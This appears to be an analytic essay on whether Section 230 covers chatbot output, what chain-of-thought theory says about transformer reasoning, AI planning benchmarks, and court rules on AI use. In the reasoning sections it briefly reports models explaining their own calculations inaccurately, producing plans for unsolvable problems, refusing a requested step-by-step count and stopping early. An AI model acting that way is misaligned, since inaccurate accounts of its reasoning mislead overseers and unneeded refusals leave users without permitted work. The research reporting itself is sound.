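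In the transcript, Gorsuch's remark is less conclusive than it sounds. He was working from what he took to be the plaintiffs' argument against the "neutral tools" rule, the idea that a service keeps its immunity if its tools treat lawful and unlawful content alike. He asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Eric Schnapper, to "assume that's right" for his next question. Schnapper answered that it was not the plaintiffs' theory, though he was willing to accept it. The Court did not interpret Section 230 in that case. Even so, Gorsuch had identified a weakness in the position Miers was about to take. A program can apply the same neutral rules to every prompt and still write something new, so its neutrality does not show that somebody else wrote the result.

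Matt Perault, then at the University of North Carolina's Center on Technology Policy, had argued that courts would see ChatGPT as a co-creator of its output because it drafts text itself. He and Miers debated the point on the Lawfare podcast episode *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT?* They disagreed less about policy than about whether the 1996 law protects chatbots. Like Miers, Perault feared that companies without immunity would face a "compliance minefield" of differing state rules and restrict their products, and Miers quoted him at length on this.

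The two legislators who wrote Section 230, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, sided with Perault. Cox told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law protects a service only if it did not help create the disputed content, and that when ChatGPT creates content, "Section 230 will not be a defense". Wyden, still a senator, said in February 2026 that the law was not written to cover generative AI, according to Medill on the Hill's *As Section 230 turns 30, AI emerges as new fault line* (2026). Their opinion doesn't bind courts, which apply the text Congress passed rather than what two members say about it decades later. But the law's condition about creating content "in whole or in part" supports Cox's reading quite well.

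The Congressional Research Service took neither side in its December 2023 briefing. It called autocomplete "another potential analogy" and noted that the reasoning about suggested search terms "could apply" to a product that completes sentences by predicting the next plausible word. It also described the opposite case, in which a model produces a statement that isn't in its training data and a court treats it as new information from the provider. It quoted scholars who place AI products on a spectrum from a retrieval search engine to a "creative engine", and it expected the outcome to vary with the product and the claim. The briefing cited Miers's article among its sources, but it presented the autocomplete comparison as only one of several possible arguments, and no rule was based on it.

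### The bill to exclude AI

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed generative AI from the law's protection. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, attacked the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. He suggested that the senators must secretly agree with Miers, because they would not need the bill if Section 230 already excluded AI companies. This inference is weak, since legislators often write bills to settle an unclear point of law before courts rule on it.

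Masnick's objection to the bill's drafting is better. The bill defined generative AI as any system that can produce "novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. That could include a search engine's automatic summaries or a writing aid inside a social network. Companies might then lose protection for features that courts had previously treated as covered. He also pointed out that immunity matters mostly because it ends hopeless cases cheaply. Without Section 230, Google might well win a suit over an automatic summary, but only after an expensive exchange of evidence.

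The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, leaving the 1996 wording unchanged. Bills fail for many reasons, so the lapse is little evidence of how Congress interprets that wording.

### Miers changes her position

In January 2026 Miers, by then a law professor at the University of Akron, gave a different account in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. She said chatbots produce speech that expresses their developers' "own editorial framing" and "don't merely 'remix' third-party content". She concluded that the providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of that speech and so fall outside Section 230. She still thought it hard to justify holding a company liable if it had taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately bypassed them, and she proposed a new kind of immunity designed for generative AI.

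The Reason article does not mention her earlier view and gives no date or reason for the change. Her doubts about remixing go back to the March 2023 comments. She also changed jobs in the meantime, but that does not show why she changed her mind. She had been senior counsel at the trade association Chamber of Progress before she went to Akron, according to Stanford Law School's biography *Jess Miers*.

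Miers's 2026 argument rests on how much control developers have, not on models having acquired loops or become too clever to count as autocomplete. In 2023 she had cited human guidance as a sign that ChatGPT was a simple tool, and OpenAI's guardrails as a sign that it did not encourage illegality. In 2026 she treated tight control by developers as a reason to consider them part authors. OpenAI was already shaping its models' answers through post-training in 2022, so this reason was available when she wrote the first article. At a conference in February 2026 she again stressed that building a chatbot involves "a lot of human, intentional decisions", as Medill on the Hill reported. She also argued there against a blanket exclusion of AI from Section 230, because it could affect how websites rank, sort and edit what other people post.

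Her later explanation also has a problem. When a chatbot invents an arson conviction, no developer intended to express anything about the person accused, and Google cannot predict every answer its Gemini assistant will give. Her conclusion still holds, because a company can be responsible "in part" for creating a statement it did not mean to make.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason, objects to avoiding this problem by treating the chatbot itself as the other "information content provider" and the company as only its host. He says the company's immunity would then leave a libelled person without "any recourse" against anyone. The user who asked an innocent question would not be liable, and nobody can collect damages from a program.

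### Rulings on AI-generated content

AI companies have been reluctant to test the question. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware defamation case, Google moved for dismissal on the grounds of damages, publication and actual malice, but not Section 230 (Adams, 2026). The companion-chatbot company Character.AI also did not claim Section 230 in defending a suit over its product. One person interviewed by Fortune (2025) saw this as "kind of a recognition" that the defence is probably not valid for chatbots. That is plausible, but a company may also prefer to win on safer grounds rather than risk a bad precedent. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court in the Character.AI case let product liability claims go ahead without addressing Section 230.

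The closest thing to a decision concerns an advertising tool. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors lost money after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta product that generates text and images to accompany an advertiser's message. Meta asked a federal court in California to dismiss the case under Section 230, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused in March 2026 (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

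Seeborg accepted that Meta's tool would not have produced the wording without the fraudsters' "inspiration", but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". This rejects what Miers considered her best argument in 2023, that the person who writes the prompt creates the content. Meta also maintained that its tools were neutral. The court answered that Section 230 lets a service structure the information users provide, but not "create the information itself" (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). The quoted reasoning concerns who made the false statements and doesn't depend on how a language model chooses its words.

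Seeborg decided a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day and reached the opposite result. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing investments. The fraudsters had written those advertisements without help, so Section 230 protected Meta. Goldman reads *Bouck* as suggesting that the law may still cover a model that repeats existing material word for word, but not one that produces something new. The law firm Crowell & Moring draws a related distinction in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, advising that using generative AI to moderate users' posts may be protected, but using it to enhance or revise them may not be.

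But *Bouck* is a weak precedent. At that stage the judge had to take the investors' allegations as true, so he never found that Meta's tool had written the false statements. An advertising tool that embellishes a fraudster's message is also quite different from a chatbot that answers a question. And the investors lost in June 2026. Meta argued that if its own false statements had led people to buy shares, the suit was about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Seeborg agreed, so the argument that had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense also lost the investors the case. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits on that ground in July.

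Lawyers still treat the main question as open. In May 2026 Morrison Foerster (2026) described Section 230 as a "battleground" over whether a model's output is third-party information or the company's own speech. The immunity has also become less useful in California, where many AI companies are based. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) warned that services large and small would now find it harder to end such suits early. An AI company that raised Miers's original argument there and lost would generally have to defend the rest of the case before it could appeal.

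## Can a model reason without loops? Chain of thought and the tests it changed

Drawing on Stephen Wolfram's essay, Jess Miers noted that ChatGPT's network has no loops. Others have argued that a language model therefore cannot reason through a problem or make a plan. But a chatbot generates text in a loop and can read the tokens it has already written, so the limits of a single forward pass apply to it only if writing out steps doesn't help. Fourteen months before Miers's article, Google researchers had shown that it helps a great deal.

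### The same number of steps for every token

A forward pass has a fixed depth. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers for every new token, whether the user asks for the capital of France or the prime factors of a long number. A longer prompt requires more arithmetic, but the network does the extra work in parallel within each layer, without adding layers.

A game with cups shows why this might matter. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4. A model that must name the ball's final position straight away can't follow it one swap at a time if there are more swaps than layers. But it could work on pairs of swaps at the same time. In the first round, it would find that the first two swaps together move the cup at position 1 to position 5, and that the last two move the cup at position 5 to position 4.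 In the second round, it would combine these results to get the answer, position 4. Eight swaps would need three rounds and a thousand would need ten. Each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few if the list is long enough.

With this method, 96 layers would be enough for any list that a person could write down, but in practice a network may never learn the method during training. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment in which networks had to combine rearrangements without writing out any intermediate steps. They were right about 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

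With written steps, the model can write "3", "5", "2", "4". Each pass then only has to read the latest position and apply the next swap. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes written steps as a way to carry the state of a process from one pass to the next, since the model otherwise keeps nothing between passes.

### What the theorems prove

Current language models use a type of network called the transformer. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI proved that, because of its fixed depth, a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC0. Roughly, these are the problems that a large number of simple counters can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is.

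A problem is in TC0 if a family of circuits solves it, with one circuit for each input length n. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with n (as n² or n³ does), and no path from input to output may exceed a fixed length that is the same for every n. Each gate checks whether at least, or at most, some number of its inputs are 1. An "at most three" gate that receives 110011 returns 0, because four of the inputs are 1. The theorem uses the "uniform" version of TC0, in which a single program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any n.

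TC0 includes adding and multiplying whole numbers, and a single gate can tell whether a string has more ones than zeros. Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that lie outside TC0 if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, including solving systems of linear equations and the general problem of planning a series of actions. The cup game probably lies outside it too. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1, so a model can do it in one pass for lists of every length only if NC1 and TC0 are the same class, which most theorists doubt.

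The theorem assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input length. This is realistic, since GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens with numbers of 16 or 32 bits, and *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical. The theorem also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a model may still solve short cases easily. Merrill and Sabharwal stated that a model conditioning on its own earlier output, as every chatbot does, "would violate our formal setup". In July 2022, the best mathematical support for the "no control flow" claim therefore already excluded chatbots that write out their steps.

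Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then studied the excluded case, in which the model writes intermediate tokens before it answers. They found that the limit on what the model can compute depends on how many of these tokens it may write.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
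| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, the class that needs memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. The cup game needs only five states, one for each position of the ball, so the model can solve it once it can write about as many tokens as there are swaps. A few extra tokens help little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete problem that a logarithmic number of steps would make solvable.

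In their notation, CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and their general result includes

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME and SPACE refer to the number of steps and the amount of memory needed by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A second upper bound limits the time to roughly t(n)² + n². In the proof of the left-hand side, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, one machine step per token. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. The next forward pass adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, looks back for the last symbol written there, and works out the next step.

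This construction relies on three idealised assumptions. Attention, the mechanism that reads earlier tokens, must spread its weight evenly over the tokens it selects. At each position, it must cover only earlier positions, not the current one. Each layer must also be able to rescale only a chosen part of its input. The upper bounds hold with or without these assumptions. More importantly, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may never produce them, and a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model may take far too much computation to be practical.

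*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reaches much the same conclusion. Essentially all known results put a transformer without chain of thought inside TC0, while one with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Such a model has control flow in the ordinary sense. It repeats steps by writing more tokens, branches when the next token depends on an earlier result, and stops by producing the end token.

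### Written steps in 2022 and 2023

The experimental evidence came before most of the theory. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a few sample questions with worked answers and then a new question. In one example, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After samples that gave only the final number, the model answered 27. After samples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Google posted the first version in January 2022, and a later revision gives these scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

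| Model | Correct without written steps (%) | Correct with written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The samples changed the prompt and left the weights alone, so next-token prediction produced both columns.

Wei and colleagues also checked why the steps helped, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. It scored 6.5 per cent without steps and 14.3 per cent with them. When it wrote a row of dots instead, which gave it extra forward passes but nothing useful to read back, it scored 6.4 per cent. When it gave the answer before the working, it scored 6.1 per cent. The gain therefore came from useful content that the model could read before answering. The steps also raised LaMDA's score from 49.0 to 99.6 per cent on a task much like the cup game,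 in which it had to track whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it.

Chain of thought did little for small models, and most models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse with it. Someone who had only tried GPT-2 had good reason to think that writing out steps was pointless. But by March 2023, the published evidence that it helped larger models was more than a year old.

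That month, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck et al., 2023), the best-known early study of GPT-4. The paper praised the model but attributed several of its failures in arithmetic and planning to next-word prediction, which gave it no way to think ahead or revise. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the value of expressions such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8. When it answered at once, it got 58 per cent right with numbers from 0 to 9 and none right with numbers between 99 and 199. When they told it to write down every intermediate step first, it got 100 per cent right with numbers from 1 to 40 and 90 per cent right with numbers from 1 to 200.

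GPT-4 was predicting the next word in both conditions, so a weakness in answering without written steps explains these figures much better than a weakness in next-word prediction does. The figures also don't confirm the TC0 limit, because multiplication and addition are both inside TC0. A network of fixed depth could do these calculations in one pass, but GPT-4's training had not taught it to do so reliably.

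Bubeck and colleagues doubted that written steps would solve every problem. They distinguished tasks that can be completed bit by bit from "discontinuous" tasks, which depend on a sudden idea, such as a new way to use a formula or a scientific hypothesis. They thought GPT-4 would struggle with the discontinuous tasks. This prediction was more careful than the claim that a model without loops cannot reason, and it took longer to test.

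### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the most sustained case against the claim that language models can reason. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he, Valmeekam and colleagues argued that such models cannot plan or check their own plans without help. They called the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts words from counts of short word sequences. In their view, language models retrieved something resembling a plan from their training text instead of working one out.

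They argued in part that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example was asking whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No time limit set in advance is enough for every such question, yet the model will answer yes or no after the same delay. The argument is sound for a one-word answer. They addressed chain of thought in a footnote, saying that it changes the nature of the original prompt or training. This reply protects the argument but restricts it to models that show no working.

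The rest of their case came from tests. Blocksworld is a planning problem in which a player moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. Kambhampati's group used 600 problems with three to five blocks from its own benchmark, PlanBench. When given no sample solution, GPT-4 solved 210 of them. The group then disguised the problems by replacing the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, without changing the logic. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems. Renaming makes no difference to Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, which solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

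Such a collapse is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that it failed because it lacked loops. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and building the new stacks from the bottom. GPT-4 wrote its plans one move at a time and could read each move before choosing the next, so the theorems did not rule out its using this method. The group also found that chain-of-thought prompts mostly failed to improve planning, so giving a model room to write steps did not ensure that it wrote useful ones.

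OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRM stands for "large reasoning model"). It solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the disguised ones, where no earlier model had reached 5 per cent. It still solved 224 when the names were made of random letters. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, it solved only 23.6 per cent, and when a problem had no solution it usually produced a plan anyway. It cost $42.12 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

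Kambhampati's group described o1 as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs" and did not conclude that language models could plan after all. They considered o1 an approximate reasoner and the earlier models approximate retrievers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up by the group, repeats the distinction and treats o1 as a better but still fallible source of candidate plans for an outside program to check.

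This reply is partly fair. The group's original claim was about the models of the time, and reasoning models do get a different kind of training. But OpenAI had kept o1's design secret, so the group was guessing about its mechanism. The group's later paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), describes the published training method of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A transformer produces intermediate tokens and an answer, a separate program checks the answer, and training makes token sequences that end in correct answers more likely. On this account, a reasoning model is still a transformer that takes a fixed number of serial steps per token. The fixed-time argument would apply to it as much as to GPT-4, so that argument cannot explain why the reasoning model succeeded where GPT-4 failed. The difference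 lay in training and in how many tokens the model wrote before its answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues now make a different objection, which has held up better. They accept that intermediate tokens improve results but deny that users can read them as a record of how the model reached its answer. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", for instance, the only change before the next forward pass is one more token in the text. A chain of thought can help a model calculate an answer without accurately describing the calculation. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum described carrying the one, although the model had done the sum another way.

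Later models plan much better than o1-preview. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They later extended the study to models from 2026. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with random letters, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231.

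| Test | Solver | Blocksworld, ordinary names | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, 600 small problems | GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| | o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 45 mostly much larger problems | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| | GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| | Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised Blocksworld from its structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it never recognised the original in four other domains, where it solved only seven fewer problems in total when they were disguised. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core, usually for a few seconds, while the language models used far more energy. Performance also varies between current models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports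 that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on its own across four PlanBench datasets, but GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's proposed planning system.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models had a limit of their own. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 8 need 255.

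Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but only 4 in a river-crossing puzzle whose full solution takes 11. The researchers suspected that this was because the web contains fewer examples of the river puzzle. Some critics of AI took the paper as proof that reasoning models were stochastic parrots.

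Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he said Claude Opus had mostly written. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat holds three, yet Apple had scored models as failing on these cases. The objection is correct, but it does not apply to the models' failure with three pairs.

Lawsen's second objection was that a full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi is too long for a model to write. But by his estimate of 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before 9. He suggested that they chose to stop early, and quoted one model's statement that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When he asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and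 textbooks often print that program, so the result is better evidence that the models could state the method than that they could carry it out.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles and got different results. Gemini solved river crossings with up to 100 pairs when it was given only solvable cases. It also had little trouble with the small boats on which Claude had failed, although four or five pairs in a boat for three remained hard. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time and restarted from the current position, so output length could not be the obstacle. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth.

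Apple's paper was therefore right that reasoning models in early 2025 could fail to carry out a known procedure over a few hundred steps. This was a problem of reliability, which may shrink with training. The fixed depth of a forward pass does not explain it, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule and the models could write down every position. Corrêa and colleagues later recorded that GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about controlling lifts. That makes a general limit at a few hundred steps hard to defend, though it does not prove that GPT-5 could solve Apple's hardest puzzles.

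### One pass and whole systems in 2026

Predictions about what a model can do in a single pass have held up well. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 three kinds of yes-or-no question about inputs of increasing size: whether a string had more ones than zeros, whether any two numbers in a list combined with the last one to make a multiple of a given number, and whether a path joined two points in a network. The model's accuracy soon fell to chance with reasoning switched off, but was almost perfect with reasoning on, even at the lowest setting. The number of tokens it used with reasoning on grew roughly in line with problem size.

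Tomlinson and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which only a fixed amount of information about the earlier part of a text can reach the later part while the network produces one token. They proved that under this restriction, the number of written tokens needed for each of the three problems grows at least in proportion to the input's length. Real models seem more limited than the TC0 theorem implies, since counting ones and zeros is well inside TC0 and GPT-5.2 still could not do it in one pass. Being able to write steps also doesn't guarantee that a model will write the right ones. When the researchers switched off the built-in reasoning and told the model to write out its count, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total. Even with reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only about 75 per cent on the longer strings.

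Predictions about deployed systems, which write out intermediate steps, have mostly failed. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles meant to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar rule from little information. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The next version of the test, which puts the system in small interactive worlds, appeared in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading models scored below 1 per cent at the time. In November Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

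The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version by September 2026.

A model may have seen something similar to a benchmark question, since someone already knows the answer, but this is much less likely with an open problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 question about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI (2026) published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in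 *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

The local smoothing proof and the main Poincaré result also exist in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so plausible wording cannot account for these results. They also count against the doubt Bubeck and colleagues raised in 2023 about problems that need a new idea, at least for systems after GPT-4.

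## Court rules that said AI output is not reasoning

In May 2024, four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, the highest court in the Australian state of Victoria told lawyers and litigants that language models "create output that is not the product of reasoning". It also kept AI out of judges' decisions on the ground that AI lacks a reasoning process. This is the strongest grade of evidence that the autocomplete framing had influence, because an official text contains both the description of AI and the conclusion drawn from it. The Court replaced that text in May 2026, turning the practice of not using AI for decisions into a formal ban and no longer citing the lack of a reasoning process as the ground.

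### The Victorian guidelines of 2024

The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Guidelines for Litigants* describe language models in a single paragraph, which says that they "use probability to predict a given sequence of words", that they are not a legal research tool, and that users should not presume their output is correct. It tells users to check whether AI text is out of date, incomplete, inaccurate, written for another jurisdiction's law, or biased. The Court attributes the outdated law, the foreign law and the bias to the models' training data. A textbook can have all of these faults, and a careful lawyer would not need a theory of how its author thinks to check for them.

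In its paragraph on judges, the Court explained that they did not use AI to decide cases or prepare their reasons "because it does not engage in a reasoning process", or in a process specific to the case at hand. Strictly speaking, this paragraph reported what judges were doing and did not prohibit anything.

Both halves of the explanation were technically doubtful. A model given the evidence and arguments in a case calculates its output from them, so its process is specific to the case in at least that sense. By 2024 there was also plenty of evidence that writing out steps helped models solve problems. The Court's own glossary says that people can use language models to "understand and generate natural-language text", which is hard to reconcile with a flat denial of reasoning. By "reasoning", the Court may have meant a judge's own consideration of the arguments. If so, its point was about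 who should decide a case, and word prediction was barely relevant to it.

### What changed in 2026

On 14 May 2026 the Court issued a practice note (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2026) that applies to lawyers, litigants and witnesses, and *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers*, which applies to judges.

| Subject | May 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Output is "not the product of reasoning" | No such statement |
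| Word prediction | Models "use probability to predict a given sequence of words" | AI statistically predicts "the most likely combination of words" |
| Examining patterns | No such statement | AI cannot "critically examine the patterns it identifies in data" |
| Legal research | Language models are not a research tool | Judges may use AI as an aid to research |
| Judges' decisions | Judges do not presently use AI, because it does not reason | Judges "must not use GenAI for judicial decision-making" |
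| Disclosure | Parties should ordinarily tell each other what help AI gave | Users must be ready to identify AI-produced passages and explain how they checked them |
| Responsibility | Anyone who signs or files a document answers for its accuracy | The same, with a warning that lawyers may have to pay costs or face their regulator |

Alongside the ban, the judges' guidelines state only that judges consider each matter and exercise their own judgment. They make no claim about how the models work. Judges may still use AI to organise case materials, write summaries and chronologies, and proofread.

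However, the Court replaced its claim about reasoning with another claim about ability, this time about critically examining patterns. The new claim fairly describes pretraining, but it is hard to defend as a statement about what systems could do in 2026, because reasoning models routinely propose an answer, find a fault in it and try another.

The practice note's statement that AI predicts combinations of words is also too broad, because the note defines AI to include software that makes images or recommendations.

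### Why the text changed

Both sentences come almost word for word from the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the state on changing its laws. Its report on AI in the courts is dated October 2025 and, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*, reached Parliament in February 2026. One chapter, *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*, includes a model set of guidelines that uses the two sentences to explain why AI output can be "biased and misleading". The Court added the word "incorrect", so in its version the sentences explain error as well as bias.

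The Victorian Law Reform Commission never explained why its model guidelines left out the sentence on reasoning. The best evidence comes from the Court. The Commission's chapter on judges, *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, quotes the Court's representatives as saying that the 2024 statement about decisions "may need to be revisited as the technology and our understanding of it evolves". They also expected AI to have a proper place in supporting judges' decisions, and opposed making judges disclose such use, because a judge's written reasons "stand on their own" and an appeal can correct any error in them. These comments show that the Court had doubts about its statement before withdrawing it, but not that any particular advance in AI caused the change.

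The Commission listed AI's inability to "exercise the process of judicial reasoning" among its grounds for a ban, but it also gave grounds that would apply however well a model reasoned. A company that supplies the software, or a foreign state, could gain influence over the courts. Judges might defer to the software too readily, or lose skills they no longer practised. Parties are entitled to reasons that show the judge considered the issues, and a judge who relied on a system they could not explain might be unable to give such reasons.

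Stephen Gageler, the Chief Justice of Australia, helped separate these grounds from the question of what models can do. He told the profession that a model trained on the law reports could probably produce "something that looks like a well-reasoned High Court judgment". He also expected it to predict outcomes nearly as well as an individual judge, or better, within two years. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor whom the Commission quotes, argues that such a text would still not be a judgment, since "The manner of the decision is as critical as its content". In her view, a judge must exercise judgment, which differs from predicting a result or simulating an opinion. Her argument doesn't depend on how good the simulation is, so no benchmark score could refute it. But it rests on legitimacy, and people who mainly want correct decisions quickly may not accept it.

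In one place, the Commission did reason from word prediction, arguing that a system which produces the most likely output would tend to repeat past decisions, so the common law might stop adapting to new values. This is a better use of the premise than the Court's, because it identifies a way training could affect results. It is still a hypothesis. Post-training changes which outputs are likely, and a judge can ask a model for the strongest argument against a precedent as easily as for the strongest argument in its favour. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the decisions that models and judges reach in cases where the law was ready to change.

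Other Victorian courts are now writing their own rules. The County Court adopted that year's guidelines in July 2024, then issued its own practice note and judicial guidelines in June 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *AI practice note, guidelines issued for Victorian County Court users, judicial officers*).

### The English sentence that stayed

The phrase "most likely combination of words" predates both Victorian texts. It appears in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, which senior judges in England and Wales published in December 2023. The judges explained that public chatbots do not take their answers from authoritative databases. They give the words their model predicts to be most likely, which are "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

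That inference is modest and sound. A likely sentence can be false, so a judge should check it. In a list of tasks they did not recommend, the English judges wrote that "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This was a claim about the quality of the chatbots available at the time, not about whether language models can reason, and anyone could test it by giving a chatbot a legal problem.

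The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary repeated its verdict unchanged in the April 2025 version of its guidance, which also introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat on judges' own devices, and again in the October 2025 version. "Current" meant the chatbots of 2023 in the first version, but by the last it meant reasoning models. The judges may have tested the newer products and found them unconvincing, but the guidance mentions no such test.

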